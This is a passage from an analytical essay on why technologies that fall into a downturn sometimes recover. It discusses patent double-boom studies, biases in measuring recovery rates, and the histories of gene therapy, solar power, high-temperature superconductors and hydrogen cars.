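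In *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies*, Schmoch and Thielmann (2012) found that 22 of 44 complex technologies showed a distinct double boom, in which patent applications peaked, declined and then grew again. They describe this pattern as "not a strict law" but say it happens quite often.

The cycles are long. In two of the examples, industrial robots and immobilised enzymes (enzymes fixed to a solid material so that manufacturers can reuse them), patents peaked about 15 years after the first visible activity, and the second boom began about 10 years after the peak. That gap is longer than the five to eight years that Linden and Fenn expected a normal technology to take for the whole hype cycle.

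In their summary, Schmoch and Thielmann set no minimum depth for the decline and do not require the second boom to exceed the first peak. Some of the 22 slumps may therefore have been much milder than a winter, and some fields may have grown again without fully recovering. Schmoch also found no matching cycle in market activity. His figure is an estimate of how often patenting picks up again after a decline, which may differ from how often funding or sales do.

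Schmoch explains the pattern as a change in what drives research. Scientific discoveries set off the first boom, as companies explore what a new field might make possible and patent what they find. The products earn too little to justify the research spending, so companies cut back and patent applications fall. The number of publications usually stops growing before patent applications peak.

The field revives when researchers solve the problem that was holding it back. Robotics revived once computer systems could handle complex control. Companies could then build robots for particular jobs, and customer demand drove the second boom. Economists call growth driven by research "science push" and growth driven by demand "market pull", though Schmoch stresses that each influences the other throughout.

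A technology may need more than a technical breakthrough to recover. Patents on fuel cells for cars also went through a cycle, according to research by Bertram that Schmoch and Thielmann cite. The main obstacle was economic, because oil was still fairly cheap and drivers had little reason to switch. Hydrogen was also difficult to store, and there were few places to refuel.

Kreuchauff (2016), in *Fraktale Doppel-Boom-Zyklen und Querschnittstechnologien*, doubts that disappointment causes the slump and suggests that a new general-purpose technology may be replacing an old one. Nearly every industry uses such a technology, and it keeps improving for decades, as information technology has since the 1970s. On this account, a field's first boom draws on the old general-purpose technology, the slump comes during the changeover, and the second boom draws on the new one.

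Kreuchauff supports the idea with two mathematical models of economic growth, to which he added a store of basic knowledge that builds up gradually and then spreads between technologies. People foresee the future perfectly in the first model and face uncertainty in the second. Growth is cyclical in both, and a double boom appears when one general-purpose technology follows another. The first model matters most to his argument because people who know what is coming cannot be disappointed by it, so a slump in that model would show that disappointment is not necessary to explain one.

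But a model can show only that this mechanism could produce double booms, not that it produced the ones Schmoch found. Robotics fits both explanations, because computer control removed the field's main technical obstacle, as Schmoch says, and was also an application of the general-purpose technology then spreading through the economy. The dates of the slumps could help to distinguish between the explanations. If disappointing early products cause the slumps, fields should slump at similar ages, whereas a new general-purpose technology should make old and young fields slump at around the same time.

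How much a forecaster can learn from the 22 cases depends on which explanation is right. In Schmoch's account, each field had to solve its own problem, so the cases are largely independent. If Kreuchauff is right, many of the fields may have recovered because of the same change in the wider economy, and the 22 recoveries might provide little more evidence than one or two would. A forecaster would then also have to look outside a depressed field for signs of revival.

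### Why "four in ten" and "half" are not comparable

Schmoch's figure of one half corresponds to The Economist's estimate that a fifth of all technologies complete the cycle, because it is a share of all the technologies he studied, some of which may never have declined. The Economist's figure of four in ten covers only technologies that had fallen.

Together, The Economist's two estimates imply that at least half of technologies enter the trough. If 20 out of 100 technologies complete the cycle, and those 20 are four in ten of the technologies that entered the trough, then 50 entered it and 30 never came out. Of the 50 that did not enter it, some spread steadily, and others may never have attracted interest or may still have been gaining it. If a few technologies left the trough without reaching widespread use, then more than 50 must have entered it.

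Calculating a recovery rate from Schmoch's result also requires knowing how many of the 22 fields without a double boom declined and stayed down. Schmoch and Thielmann do not give this number. The table shows how much the recovery rate depends on it.

| Fields that declined and stayed down | All fields that declined | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 100% |
| 8 | 30 | 73% |
| 15 | 37 | 59% |
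| 22 | 44 | 50% |

So at least half of the technologies that fell in Schmoch's sample rose again, and the true share could be far higher. His results are much more hopeful than The Economist's, where the share was four in ten. Of all the technologies studied, including any that never fell, half of Schmoch's fell and rose again, compared with a fifth of The Economist's.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each of them counted. Gartner's entries are often narrow products or fashionable labels, while Schmoch looked at whole fields of technology. A field can outlive many of the products once associated with it, and broader categories are generally more likely to contain something that revives. By 2003, Linden and Fenn were listing expert systems among the technologies that had shrunk to niche uses, but AI as a whole went on to its largest boom. Whether a forecaster would record that as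 a failure or a recovery depends on whether they count methods or fields.

### Missing, renamed and unfinished cases

Technologies often leave Gartner's charts before anyone can tell how they turned out. Gartner (2024) dropped three entries from that year's AI chart. It folded "operational AI systems" into another entry and left data labelling to a different chart, where it was more relevant. It removed AI kits for hobbyists and schools because they no longer attracted any hype. Only the kits look like a possible failure, and they may have kept selling after the hype ended.

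Gartner has also limited some entries to three years on a chart to make room for new ones. A technology that needs five to eight years to move along the curve can't finish in that time. The charts are useful to Gartner's clients, who want to know what is new, but they are a poor record of what later happened to the technologies.

The recovery rate can depend heavily on how missing cases are counted. In an invented example, 100 technologies enter the trough, of which 40 later appear on the slope, 15 clearly fail, and 45 leave the charts while still in the trough. Counting all 45 as failures gives a recovery rate of 40%, leaving them out gives 73%, and assuming they all recovered gives 85%. The Economist does not explain how it treated such cases, and its figure of four in ten would be too low if it counted many of them as failures.

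This is less of a problem with patent records, because patent offices keep recording applications after a subject goes out of fashion. But researchers must still decide which patents belong to a field, and their decision can change the apparent date of a slump. Before forecasting a second boom in nanotechnology, Schmoch and Thielmann tried several ways of finding the relevant patents. Applications under one of the European Patent Office's classification codes had been falling since 2005, but those found by a keyword search did not fall until 2009.

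Renaming can hide a technology's recovery. If developers revive a technology under a new name after it falls out of favour, someone tracking the names would record one technology that never recovered and another that succeeded without a slump. This would lower the measured recovery rate and make success without a slump look more common than it is. Companies did something like this when they relabelled their expert systems "business logic". Linden and Fenn give a more complicated case from the 1990s, when machine learning, then a branch of AI, merged with statistical methods to become "data mining".

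Keeping an old name can cause the opposite error. If the name survives but the work behind it changes completely, the data show a recovery even though the original technology is still out of use. Researchers can avoid both errors by tracing methods and people as well as names, but this takes far more work than reading charts.

Every study also has an end date, and technologies that fell shortly before it have had little time to recover. In 2003 Linden and Fenn classed video on demand as a "ghost", a technology that worked but had too little demand. Anyone counting recoveries that year would have called it a failure, but years later streaming made it an ordinary way to watch television.

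A simple example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that ten technologies fall in each year from 2000 to 2016, the period Mullany covered, and that 60% of them eventually recover, each taking exactly five years. By the end of 2016, only those that fell in 2011 or earlier had time to recover. That gives 72 recoveries among 170 technologies, an observed rate of 42%, although the true rate is 60%. If recovery takes ten years, as it did for patents in robotics, the observed rate drops to 25%.

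A longer record reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If The Economist's data ran from 2000 to 2024, the same calculation would give 48% for five-year recoveries and 36% for ten-year ones. The magazine's figure of four in ten is therefore compatible with a true recovery rate of around 60%, even if every technology was classified correctly. The simplest remedy is to count only technologies that fell long enough ago to have had time to recover. In the ten-year example for Mullany's period, 70 technologies fell by 2006 and 42 of them recovered, which gives the correct rate of 60%.

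Unfinished cases affect Schmoch's count too. If a field takes about 25 years to reach its second boom, one that began in 1985 would reach it around 2010, three years after he published. Some of the 22 fields without a double boom may have been too young to have had one. The share of fields that eventually boom twice would then be higher than half.

The choice of technologies is harder to correct for because it can raise or lower the recovery rate. Gartner (2016) selected the emerging technologies on that year's chart from more than 2,000 candidates, looking for those most likely to give companies a competitive advantage within five to ten years. If its analysts choose well, the technologies on the chart should recover more often than the ones they left out. If publicity sways them, the chart will include too many overhyped technologies, which should recover less often. The charts may also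 affect whether a technology recovers, since Steinert and Leifer found that they strongly influence how large companies invest. Placing a technology in the trough could put off the customers it needs to recover.

Survivorship bias is the likelier problem with Schmoch's sample. A researcher can follow patents over several decades only in a field that lasted long enough for people to recognise it as one. Fields that faded after a brief first boom are easy to overlook. If his sample missed 16 such fields, including them would lower the share with a double boom from half to 22 out of 60, or 37%. The lowest possible recovery rate would also be 37%, slightly below The Economist's four in ten.

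## What ended the downturns in gene therapy and solar power?

Gene therapy and solar power both recovered from serious downturns. Their histories partly show how long a recovery takes, what causes it and who funds a field in the meantime, which a recovery rate alone doesn't show. Researchers spent years making gene therapy safer before investors returned, and much of that funding has disappeared again since 2021. American solar power lost most of its research budget in the 1980s and most of its venture capital after 2008, but the world kept installing more panels.

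### Gene therapy's first boom

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. The carrier, called a vector, is usually a virus that researchers have altered so that it can't reproduce. In September 1990 American doctors used the method on a girl whose immune system lacked a vital enzyme. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) reports that her body made more of the enzyme for a while, but she was also taking it as a drug, so nobody could tell how much the new genes had helped. Just over five years later, more than 100 trials were under way with nearly 600 patients, according to Kreeger's *Pioneer James Wilson Reflects On Gene Therapy's Hopes, Hype*.

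In 1995 an expert panel told the US National Institutes of Health that gene therapy researchers had oversold their progress. The panel found that most trials were too poorly designed to answer basic questions, and urged the field to go back to studying vectors and the cells they enter. The overselling was worse in some countries than in others. Meyer (2016), in *Expectations and Beliefs in Science Communication*, found clear differences between British, Danish and German discussions of the time. The boom continued despite the panel's warning, and new trials reached 117 in 1999, according to Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017) in *Gene therapies development*.

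That year Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disease, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors infused an adenovirus, a common type of virus, into the artery supplying his liver. His immune system reacted far more strongly than those of earlier patients, his organs failed one after another, and he died four days later. Two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. The university suspended the research, and regulators tightened their supervision.

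The next setback came from a treatment for children born without a functioning immune system. Doctors in France had treated them with a retrovirus, which inserts its genes into the patient's chromosomes. The children's immune systems recovered, but in some of them the new gene was inserted beside a gene that can cause cancer. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* reports that five of the 20 patients in trials of this kind developed leukaemia, and one died. After the second French case, in January 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted all trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the ban three months later, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

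### How far gene therapy fell

Investors lost interest in small gene therapy companies, and large companies dismissed the treatment as "always five years away", according to *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?*. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* reports that research grants also declined sharply, especially for laboratory work and for making vectors. Neither paper gives a figure, so how much funding fell is unknown.

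The number of new trials fell much less. Hanna and colleagues give only the peaks (117 new trials in 1999, 120 in 2008 and 163 in 2015), but their totals limit how low the average for the other years could have been. Of the 2,335 trials they count from 1989 to 2015, 521 date from 2012 or later, which leaves 1,814 up to 2011. If 500 of those began before 1999, a high estimate given Kreeger's count, then the 11 years from 2000 to 2011 other than 2008 averaged about 98 new trials each, 16% below the 1999 peak. A single year could have been well below that average.

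Funding can fall sharply even when the number of trials does not, though. Almost 95% of these trials were in the early phases, when researchers test safety or look for first signs of benefit in small groups of patients. A university hospital can run an early-phase trial on a budget too small for a late-stage one. The years after 1999 were certainly a downturn, but research activity only dipped, so whether they were a winter depends on the missing funding figures.

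### Safer viruses, then money

Vectors were the obstacle in gene therapy, and researchers gradually improved them. They deleted more of the adenovirus's genes and changed the outer proteins of retroviruses to control which cells they could enter. Many turned to the adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that provokes a milder immune reaction. Safer vectors became available from 2007, according to *20 Years of Legislation*, and successful trials followed in inherited blindness, haemophilia and several blood diseases.

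Hanna and colleagues give more weight to the European Union's 2012 approval of Glybera, a treatment for a very rare disorder of fat metabolism. They think this first approval persuaded companies to invest. The timing fits, but Glybera was a poor example of gene therapy's commercial promise. Its maker wanted about €1.1 million per patient, the French health authority declined to recommend it, and its German counterpart could not quantify the benefit. BioCentury's *Gene therapy's coming of age* (2015) polled experts about the new boom. Most agreed that better vectors had laid the groundwork, but some thought excitement over two related techniques, gene editing and CAR-T cells (immune cells that doctors re-engineer to attack cancer), had triggered it.

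Better vectors seem the more likely cause of gene therapy's recovery, since they came first and Glybera depended on one. But the number of new trials fell between 2009 and 2012, after the safer vectors had arrived. The financial crisis may explain some of the decline, and Hanna and colleagues blame reports of side effects.

Little is documented about who funded gene therapy during the downturn. Universities and hospitals did much of the work, relying on government grants and charities. Italy's Telethon Foundation, one of those charities, funded the research behind Strimvelis, a treatment for the same enzyme deficiency that doctors had tried to treat in 1990. European regulators approved Strimvelis in 2016. *Navigating disruption in the PID landscape* reports that Telethon took over the licence when the commercial producer dropped the treatment in 2022.

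The number of new gene therapy trials a year passed its 1999 peak in 2008, but investors took about 13 years to return. According to BioCentury, they put almost $6 billion into the field in the 18 months to July 2015. Investment reached $22.7 billion in 2021, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *2021 annual report*, though this figure also covers cell therapy and tissue engineering. The database that Hanna and colleagues used held 3,900 trials by March 2023, according to *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024). That implies about 215 new trials a year since 2015, nearly twice the 1999 peak, unless many of the additions were older trials that the database had missed.

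### The second fall

Cell and gene therapy companies raised $11.1 billion in 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Cell and gene therapy sector to enter disciplined, sustainable growth phase* (2026). That is 51% less than in 2021, or nearly 60% less after inflation, although the 2021 total covers slightly more kinds of treatment. Funding for gene therapy alone may have fallen further. A November 2025 opinion piece in The Medicine Maker puts the drop in gene therapy venture capital at more than 80% since 2020–21, without giving a source.

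The retreat began before the 2025 deaths of trial patients, to which the same piece attributes it. In 2023, Takeda gave up early AAV research and Biogen made early gene therapy work a lower priority. Biogen later ended its AAV work completely, and Fierce Biotech's *Biogen officially ends all AAV gene therapy work, prompting team restructure* lists Roche and Vertex among the other companies that had cut back. AAV vectors are very expensive to make, can damage the liver and can't be given to the same patient twice.

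Even approved treatments sold badly. Pfizer withdrew its haemophilia treatment, Beqvez, because few patients or doctors wanted it, according to pharmaphorum's *Pfizer drops Beqvez, leaving its gene therapy cupboard bare*. Bluebird bio had three treatments approved in the United States and still had to sell itself cheaply to private equity firms. Several companies now had a safe product to sell, which none had in the early 2000s, but each patient needs only one dose, the diseases are rare, and a dose can cost more than $2 million. Some treatments have sold well. The industry's trade body counts four cell and gene therapies as blockbusters, including Zolgensma, which treats a muscle-wasting disease in children.

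The bad news continued through 2026. Passage Bio, a gene therapy company once worth more than $1 billion, agreed to a merger that leaves its shareholders with 7% of the combined business (Jensen, 2026, *Remix to go public in reverse merger with once high-flying Passage Bio*). One of its founders was James Wilson, who had run the institute where Gelsinger was treated. In September, shares in uniQure, the company behind Glybera, fell 41% after disappointing results in Huntington's disease (Taylor, 2026, *uniQure stock crashes as Huntington’s gene therapy data weaken*). A week later, Caribou stopped work on a cell therapy for lymphoma that was ready for late-stage testing. It could not raise the money (Jensen, 2026, *Caribou to halt CAR-T work, lay off staff amid ‘challenging’ funding climate*).

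Total deal values look much stronger, but mostly because of acquisitions. ISCT's *Tracking Investment in CGT* (2026), from a professional society for cell and gene therapy, counts $16.6 billion in acquisitions and financing in the first half of 2026, against $12.0 billion in all of 2025. Acquisitions account for $13.9 billion of that, and one purchase made up most of the first quarter's total. The remaining financing came to about $2.7 billion, compared with roughly $2 billion in a typical half of 2025, and ISCT sees no clear evidence of a rise. Investors have also changed their preferences. In the second quarter, AAV companies received $222 million of the $1.65 billion in large venture rounds, while companies working with RNA received $589 million.

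Research has shrunk far less than funding. The number of treatments in development fell modestly in late 2025, mostly among those not yet tested in humans, according to Citeline's *Q4 2025 Gene, Cell, & RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026). The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Q4 2025 Sector Snapshot* (2026) still counts 2,130 clinical trials and 1,856 developers. Headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* report FDA approval of a treatment for hearing loss and a late-stage success for a gene-editing drug.

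### A recovery or a cycle?

Measured by new trials, gene therapy recovered from its first fall and later far exceeded its old peak. Its second fall shows that a field can decline again after recovering.

Tim Hunt, who heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, predicts that gene therapy will succeed. He compares it to monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that became a $250 billion market after repeated setbacks. Kapoor, Klueter and James Wilson (2017) use the same comparison to make nearly the opposite point. In their account, antibodies progressed smoothly from the 1990s on, while gene therapy struggled to get past its clinical failures. Whichever account is right, one successful precedent chosen by the head of a trade body is poor evidence of what will happen next. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared gene therapy with internet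 telephony and high-temperature superconductors, where the promised boom never came, and found that patterns of hype vary a lot.

In both falls, investors retreated much further than researchers. But the causes differed, and funding seems to have stayed higher in the second. The $11.1 billion raised in 2025 is well above the roughly $4 billion a year that BioCentury reported for 2014 and 2015, even allowing for inflation, although the 2025 figure includes cell therapy. Some of the second fall probably had little to do with gene therapy, since corporate investment in AI also fell steeply after 2021, as interest rates rose and investors became more cautious everywhere. But AI investment has since passed its old peak and gene therapy investment has not, so the wider market can't be the whole explanation. The evidence fits a recovery followed by a new downturn better than it fits a regular cycle,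 which two falls could hardly establish.

### Solar power's lost research budget

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government spent heavily on solar panel research, then cut most of that funding under President Reagan. The federal research budget for solar panels fell from about $150 million in 1981 to about $35 million by the end of the decade, a drop of roughly three-quarters, or more than 80% after inflation. It did not return to $150 million until the late 2000s, by which time inflation had more than halved what the money could buy.

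American solar research went through a winter, but solar technology as a whole did not. World production of solar cells grew from about 7 megawatts in 1980 to about 46 megawatts in 1990. Japan's government kept funding research, and manufacturers found customers who would pay a high price for small amounts of electricity, such as makers of pocket calculators and operators of radio relays far from power lines. In the 1990s, Japan and Germany began to subsidise rooftop panels.

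### The clean-technology bust

The second downturn followed a boom in "cleantech", a label for solar panels, batteries, biofuels and anything else that might replace fossil fuels. From about 2006, Silicon Valley's venture capitalists invested in it as oil and gas prices rose and governments offered subsidies. First-round investments, the first large sums that a start-up raises, rose from $123 million for 16 companies in 2006 to nearly $1 billion for more than 100 in 2008, according to Clean Energy Trust. From 2009 on, barely 25 companies a year received first-round investments.

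*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016), a study for the MIT Energy Initiative, found that venture capitalists put $25 billion into cleantech between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it. Their yearly investment fell by at least 60%, from over $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013, and stayed near that level. Founders started 75 cleantech companies in 2007 and 24 in 2013.

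Gaddy and colleagues compared cleantech, software and medical companies that had raised a first round in those six years, estimating what the first-round investors had got back by the end of 2014. More than 90% of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 returned less than investors had put in. Returns varied greatly by type of business.

| Type of cleantech company | Returned to first-round investors per dollar |
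|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |
| Software | about $3.50 |
| Financing and building projects such as solar farms | 25 cents |
| Other, such as efficiency consultants and waste processing | 20 cents |

These estimates are rough. Most of the companies had neither closed nor been sold, and Gaddy and colleagues valued a company at zero if it had raised no money for three years, which may overstate the losses. They also assumed that investors broke even on every sale at an undisclosed price, which probably understates them. A single company could change the result for a whole year. Cleantech companies funded in 2010 returned 45% a year to investors if Nest is included, a smart thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion, and lost 23% a year without it. The start date also excludes Tesla, whose first-round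 investors in 2004 made about 26 times their money. *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, a peer-reviewed version by Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017), kept the main finding that investors got back less than half their capital.

### Cheap panels ruined the solar start-ups

Solyndra, Nanosolar and Miasole were trying to replace silicon, the standard material for solar cells, with a thin film that they expected to be lighter and cheaper. They needed years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build factories. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were expanding production of silicon panels so quickly that prices collapsed. A panel cost around $4 per watt of capacity in 2008, less than $1 in 2013 and about 10 cents in 2024. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, despite more than $500 million in federal loan guarantees.

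The fall in price that ruined the start-ups also made solar power succeed. The world installed about 7 gigawatts of panels in 2008 and nearly 40 in 2013, while venture investment in cleantech dropped by 60%. In 2024 and 2025 it installed roughly 600 gigawatts a year. The fall in price also explains how solar investment could decline from 2011 to 2013, as Grunewald noted, even though buyers got more panels.

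Governments and electricity customers paid for this growth. Germany guaranteed generous prices for solar power throughout the 2000s and recovered the cost through household bills. The US stimulus programme provided more than $100 billion for clean energy between 2009 and 2011, and Chinese banks kept lending to panel makers that were losing money. None of them needed a quick profit, unlike venture capitalists, whose funds usually last ten years and who expect to sell a company within three to five years of a major investment. Venture capitalists returned around 2021 and invested far more than in 2008, but by then they called the field "climate tech" and included more in it, so the recovery has no exact date.

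### Recovery for whom?

The measures disagree so much, in both fields, that one recovery date for each would be misleading.

| Downturn | Measure | Drawdown | Time from peak to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy, from 1999 | New trials | About 16% in an average year; the low is unknown | 9 years |
| Gene therapy, from 1999 | Investors' interest | Large; no figure | About 13 years to return |
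| Cell and gene therapy, from 2021 | Money raised | 51% by 2025 | Not yet recovered |
| US solar research, from 1981 | Federal budget | About 75% | Over 25 years, before inflation |
| Solar power, 1980s | Cells produced worldwide | None | None needed |
| Cleantech, from 2008 | Venture capital | At least 60% | About 13 years, under a broader label |
| Solar power, from 2008 | Panels installed worldwide | None | None needed |

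Most of these recoveries came too late for the people who had funded the booms. A ten-year venture fund that bought gene therapy shares in 1999 would have had to close in 2009, three years before other investors wanted those shares. Its managers could have lost their clients' money even if they were right about the science.

Even solar companies that survived the early years often failed later. Gaddy and colleagues name four whose share offerings in 2005 and 2006 encouraged venture capitalists to invest in solar: Q-Cells, Suntech, SunPower and First Solar. Q-Cells became insolvent in 2012, as did Suntech's main subsidiary in 2013. SunPower went bankrupt in 2024, when the world was installing more panels than ever. Only First Solar survived. Most of the benefit of cheaper panels went to buyers.

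Solar power looks like a failure if judged by its early shareholders' returns, but there was no downturn in the number of panels. The choice of measure also affects any base rate that mixes share prices, funding and use. Shareholders can lose nearly everything while a field thrives, so their losses are a poor guide to whether the technology will last.

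## Why did recoveries fail or stall in superconductors, hydrogen cars and nuclear power?

Gene therapy and solar power both recovered on at least one measure, so considering only those two may make a depressed field's prospects look too good. Forecasters also expected high-temperature superconductors, hydrogen cars and nuclear power to boom or revive by particular dates, but the growth never came, came decades late or happened in only a few countries.

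### The superconductor rush of 1987

When cold enough, a superconductor carries electricity without resistance, so it wastes no energy as heat. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911, but the first practical materials came only in the 1960s and had to be cooled in liquid helium to about 4 kelvin (4 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). Helium is expensive and awkward to handle, which kept superconductors mostly in laboratories and hospital scanners.

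In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, reported a copper-oxide ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, about 50% above the previous record, according to UC Davis. Within months other researchers had a related material that worked at 93 kelvin, so it could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is much cheaper than helium. In March 1987 some 2,000 physicists waited in the corridors for a special session that lasted into the small hours. More than one speaker told the audience that the world had changed. One of the physicists who waited, who later ran America's National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, recalls the optimism in Scientific American's *The “Woodstock of Physics” Is Finally Living Up to Its Promise*.

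Japanese forecasters expected a superconductor market of $20 billion to $34 billion a year by 2000, according to a newspaper article quoted in *Superconductivity Research* (Rowell, 1988). Rowell, a research manager at an American telephone laboratory, found some of the promised dates hard to believe. Industrial laboratories had produced only 21% of the papers he counted from an applied superconductivity conference in October 1986, just before news of high-temperature superconductors spread. By then, the older superconductors had been good enough for strong magnets for a quarter of a century, but they had never grown into much of an industry.

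In *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Perspective* (1990), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, forecast that widespread commercial use was 10 to 20 years away. It based this on the history of older superconductors, which had taken roughly that long to get from laboratory to market. This was an early example of the outside view, or forecasting from the record of similar cases. The office thought simple sensors might be on sale within five years, but that uses in electric power and transport would take more than 15, if they were feasible at all. The American companies it surveyed expected, on average, to sell their first product in 1992. The Japanese companies, which were spending about 50% more on research, expected to do so in 2000.

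Even the lower Japanese forecast for 2000 was too high. In 1997 worldwide sales of all superconducting products, old and new, were $2.0 billion, according to Supercond. Week's *Conectus releases recent market survey for global and European superconductivity markets* (1998). That was a tenth of the forecast. Conectus, a consortium of European superconductor companies, nevertheless estimated that the market might reach $45 billion by 2020, with most of the new uses relying on high-temperature materials. BCC Research's *Superconductors* (2020) put the actual figure at $5.7 billion. Conectus's estimate required growth of more than 14% a year, but sales grew by less than 5%, or about 2.5% after inflation. The two sources may have defined the market differently, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

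### Brittle ceramics and expensive tape

The early forecasters underestimated how hard it would be to make wire. Ceramics are brittle, so manufacturers can't draw them into wire as they do with metal. They also consist of many small crystals, and current passes poorly between crystals unless they line up almost perfectly. Magnetic fields also enter the material as tiny whirlpools of current, and resistance returns if the whirlpools start to move. *The prospects of high-temperature superconductors* (Molodyk and Larbalestier, 2023) describes more than 20 years of intense research on holding them in place with deliberate defects.

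The solution was a tape. Manufacturers coat a metal ribbon with a thin layer of aligned crystals, then grow the superconductor on top so that its crystals copy the alignment. Silver and copper protect the superconducting layer, which is only one to three thousandths of a millimetre thick. Most of this happens in vacuum chambers, which are expensive and slow. It took more than 15 years to produce usable conductors, even in lengths well under a kilometre.

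By then the main obstacle was the price. The industry measures it in dollars per kiloampere-metre, the cost of enough conductor to carry 1,000 amperes over one metre. In 2023 Molodyk and Larbalestier gave a price of $150 to $200 and said superconductors would spread widely in electric power at about $50. They thought the price could soon fall to about $100. (Molodyk is a director and shareholder of a company that makes the tape.) Nearly two years later, *HTS Potential and Needs for Future Accelerator Magnets* (Bottura and Bordini, 2025) still gave the range as $150 to $200.

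The longer trend is better. *High Field Magnet Programme* (2025) reports that the tape's price fell about fourfold in ten years. It could fall further because the tape costs 100 to 200 times as much as its raw materials, according to Bottura and Bordini. The ratio for the metal alloy in hospital scanners is about three. For very strong magnets, the tape already costs about as much as the main older alternative for the same current.

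### Half the papers, and a forecast of none

Many researchers left during the long wait for wire. Durrani (2006) reported in *Slow death for a hot topic* that one physics database listed about 8,500 papers on superconductivity in 1990 and about 4,400 in 2006. The study behind that article, Barth and Marx's *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, found that the number of papers on the copper-oxide materials had fallen 70% to 80% from its peak around 1989. Scientific publishing as a whole had roughly doubled since those materials were discovered. These counts show a clear winter in basic research on these superconductors, though they don't measure funding.

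Barth and Marx fitted a straight line to the counts and concluded that papers would stop entirely between 2010 and 2015 unless someone made a groundbreaking discovery. They were wrong. Japanese researchers did discover a new family of iron-based superconductors in 2008, but the forecast was fragile even without that. A line from the 1990 peak through the 2006 figure reaches zero in about 2023, so the earlier dates must depend on which years they fitted. The more serious problem was that Barth and Marx counted basic research and, as they warned, databases cover applied work poorly. Engineers were learning to make kilometre-long tapes while the counts were falling.

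### A recovery that depends on fusion

The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that the main uses might be ones nobody could yet foresee. Companies trying to build small fusion reactors eventually raised production of the tape. Their reactors use magnets to hold extremely hot hydrogen in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Physics World's *The quest for better fusion reactors* explains that the power of such a reactor grows roughly with the cube of its radius but with the fourth power of its magnetic field. Doubling the field would let a reactor with about 40% of the radius produce the same power. Only the high-temperature materials can carry enough current in fields that strong.

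Manufacturers made about 1,000 kilometres of tape in 2020 and more than 10,000 in 2024. One compact reactor could need up to 20,000, so the 2024 output might have supplied half a reactor. The growth seems to be continuing. In September 2026 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced a record single order of tape from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura. The same month, World Nuclear News reported that Proxima Fusion and the state of Lower Saxony would look for a site for Europe's first large factory for fusion-grade tape (*Proxima announces plan for German HTS production facility*, 2026). Proxima then agreed to work with Fujikura on a German factory, though the companies will first study whether it makes technical and commercial sense (Dantz, *Proxima Fusion and Fujikura Join Forces to Advance Industrial-Scale HTS Manufacturing*, 2026).

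All this demand comes from the fusion industry, which has never sold any electricity. Bottura and Bordini ask whether the demand will last. Neutrons from a fusion reactor also damage the tape, which starts to lose performance after about a thousandth of the damage that steel can take. No existing fusion machine runs long enough to test the tape properly. If fusion fails, the recovery in superconductors may fail too, so a forecaster should not count the two as independent successes. Magnetic trains and lossless power lines, the uses people imagined after the discovery, have still not been built on a large scale.

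### Three waves of hydrogen cars

A fuel-cell car combines hydrogen from a tank with oxygen from the air to make electricity for its motor, and emits only water. Daimler showed a prototype van in 1994 and later promised to sell cars by 2004, but that year it had only small test fleets.

Governments led the next wave. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion on hydrogen research so that a child born that year might have a hydrogen car as a first car. In 2009 the next administration tried to cut most of the funding for hydrogen cars, but Congress restored it. In 2019, when children born in 2003 were old enough to drive, Americans bought about 2,000 fuel-cell cars out of some 17 million new vehicles.

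A third wave began when Toyota started selling the Mirai at the end of 2014. Japan's government wanted 40,000 hydrogen cars on the road by 2020, but only about a tenth of that number were. Worldwide sales reached about 20,000 in 2022 and dropped to about 13,000 in 2024, when people bought some 17 million battery cars and plug-in hybrids. Shell closed its hydrogen stations for cars in California in 2024. In 2025 Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, dropped its fuel-cell programme, and General Motors stopped developing its next generation of fuel cells. Hyundai still brought out a new hydrogen car in 2025, and BMW has announced one for 2028.

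In early 2012, when oil cost more than $100 a barrel, Schmoch and Thielmann blamed moderate oil prices for holding fuel cells back, so they must have thought fuel cells needed a very high oil price. Oil lost about half its value in the months before the Mirai's launch, which fits their explanation. But battery cars also compete with petrol, and their sales grew quickly during the years of cheap oil that followed, so cheap petrol can't have been a decisive obstacle to every alternative.

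Competition from battery cars was the bigger problem for hydrogen. Battery prices fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and drivers could charge battery cars at home, while hydrogen cars needed special filling stations. Making hydrogen with electricity and turning it back into electricity in the car also wastes more than half the energy, compared with about a quarter for a battery car. In California, hydrogen cost about $36 a kilogram in 2024, so a full tank for a Mirai cost roughly $200. That tank lasted about 400 miles, which works out to 50 cents a mile, around three times the cost of petrol for an ordinary car.

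Hydrogen cars are of little use without filling stations, and nobody wants to build stations without cars. Carmakers, fuel companies and governments therefore have to believe in the technology at the same time. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, summarise work by the sociologist Kornelia Konrad on how shared expectations give many separate organisations a common reference point. Companies come to treat these expectations almost as facts, but the expectations can collapse when projects disappoint, when hopes for a competing technology rise or when financial markets turn. At least the first two happened with hydrogen cars. When one large company leaves, the others have less reason to stay, which may be why companies tend to leave around the same time.

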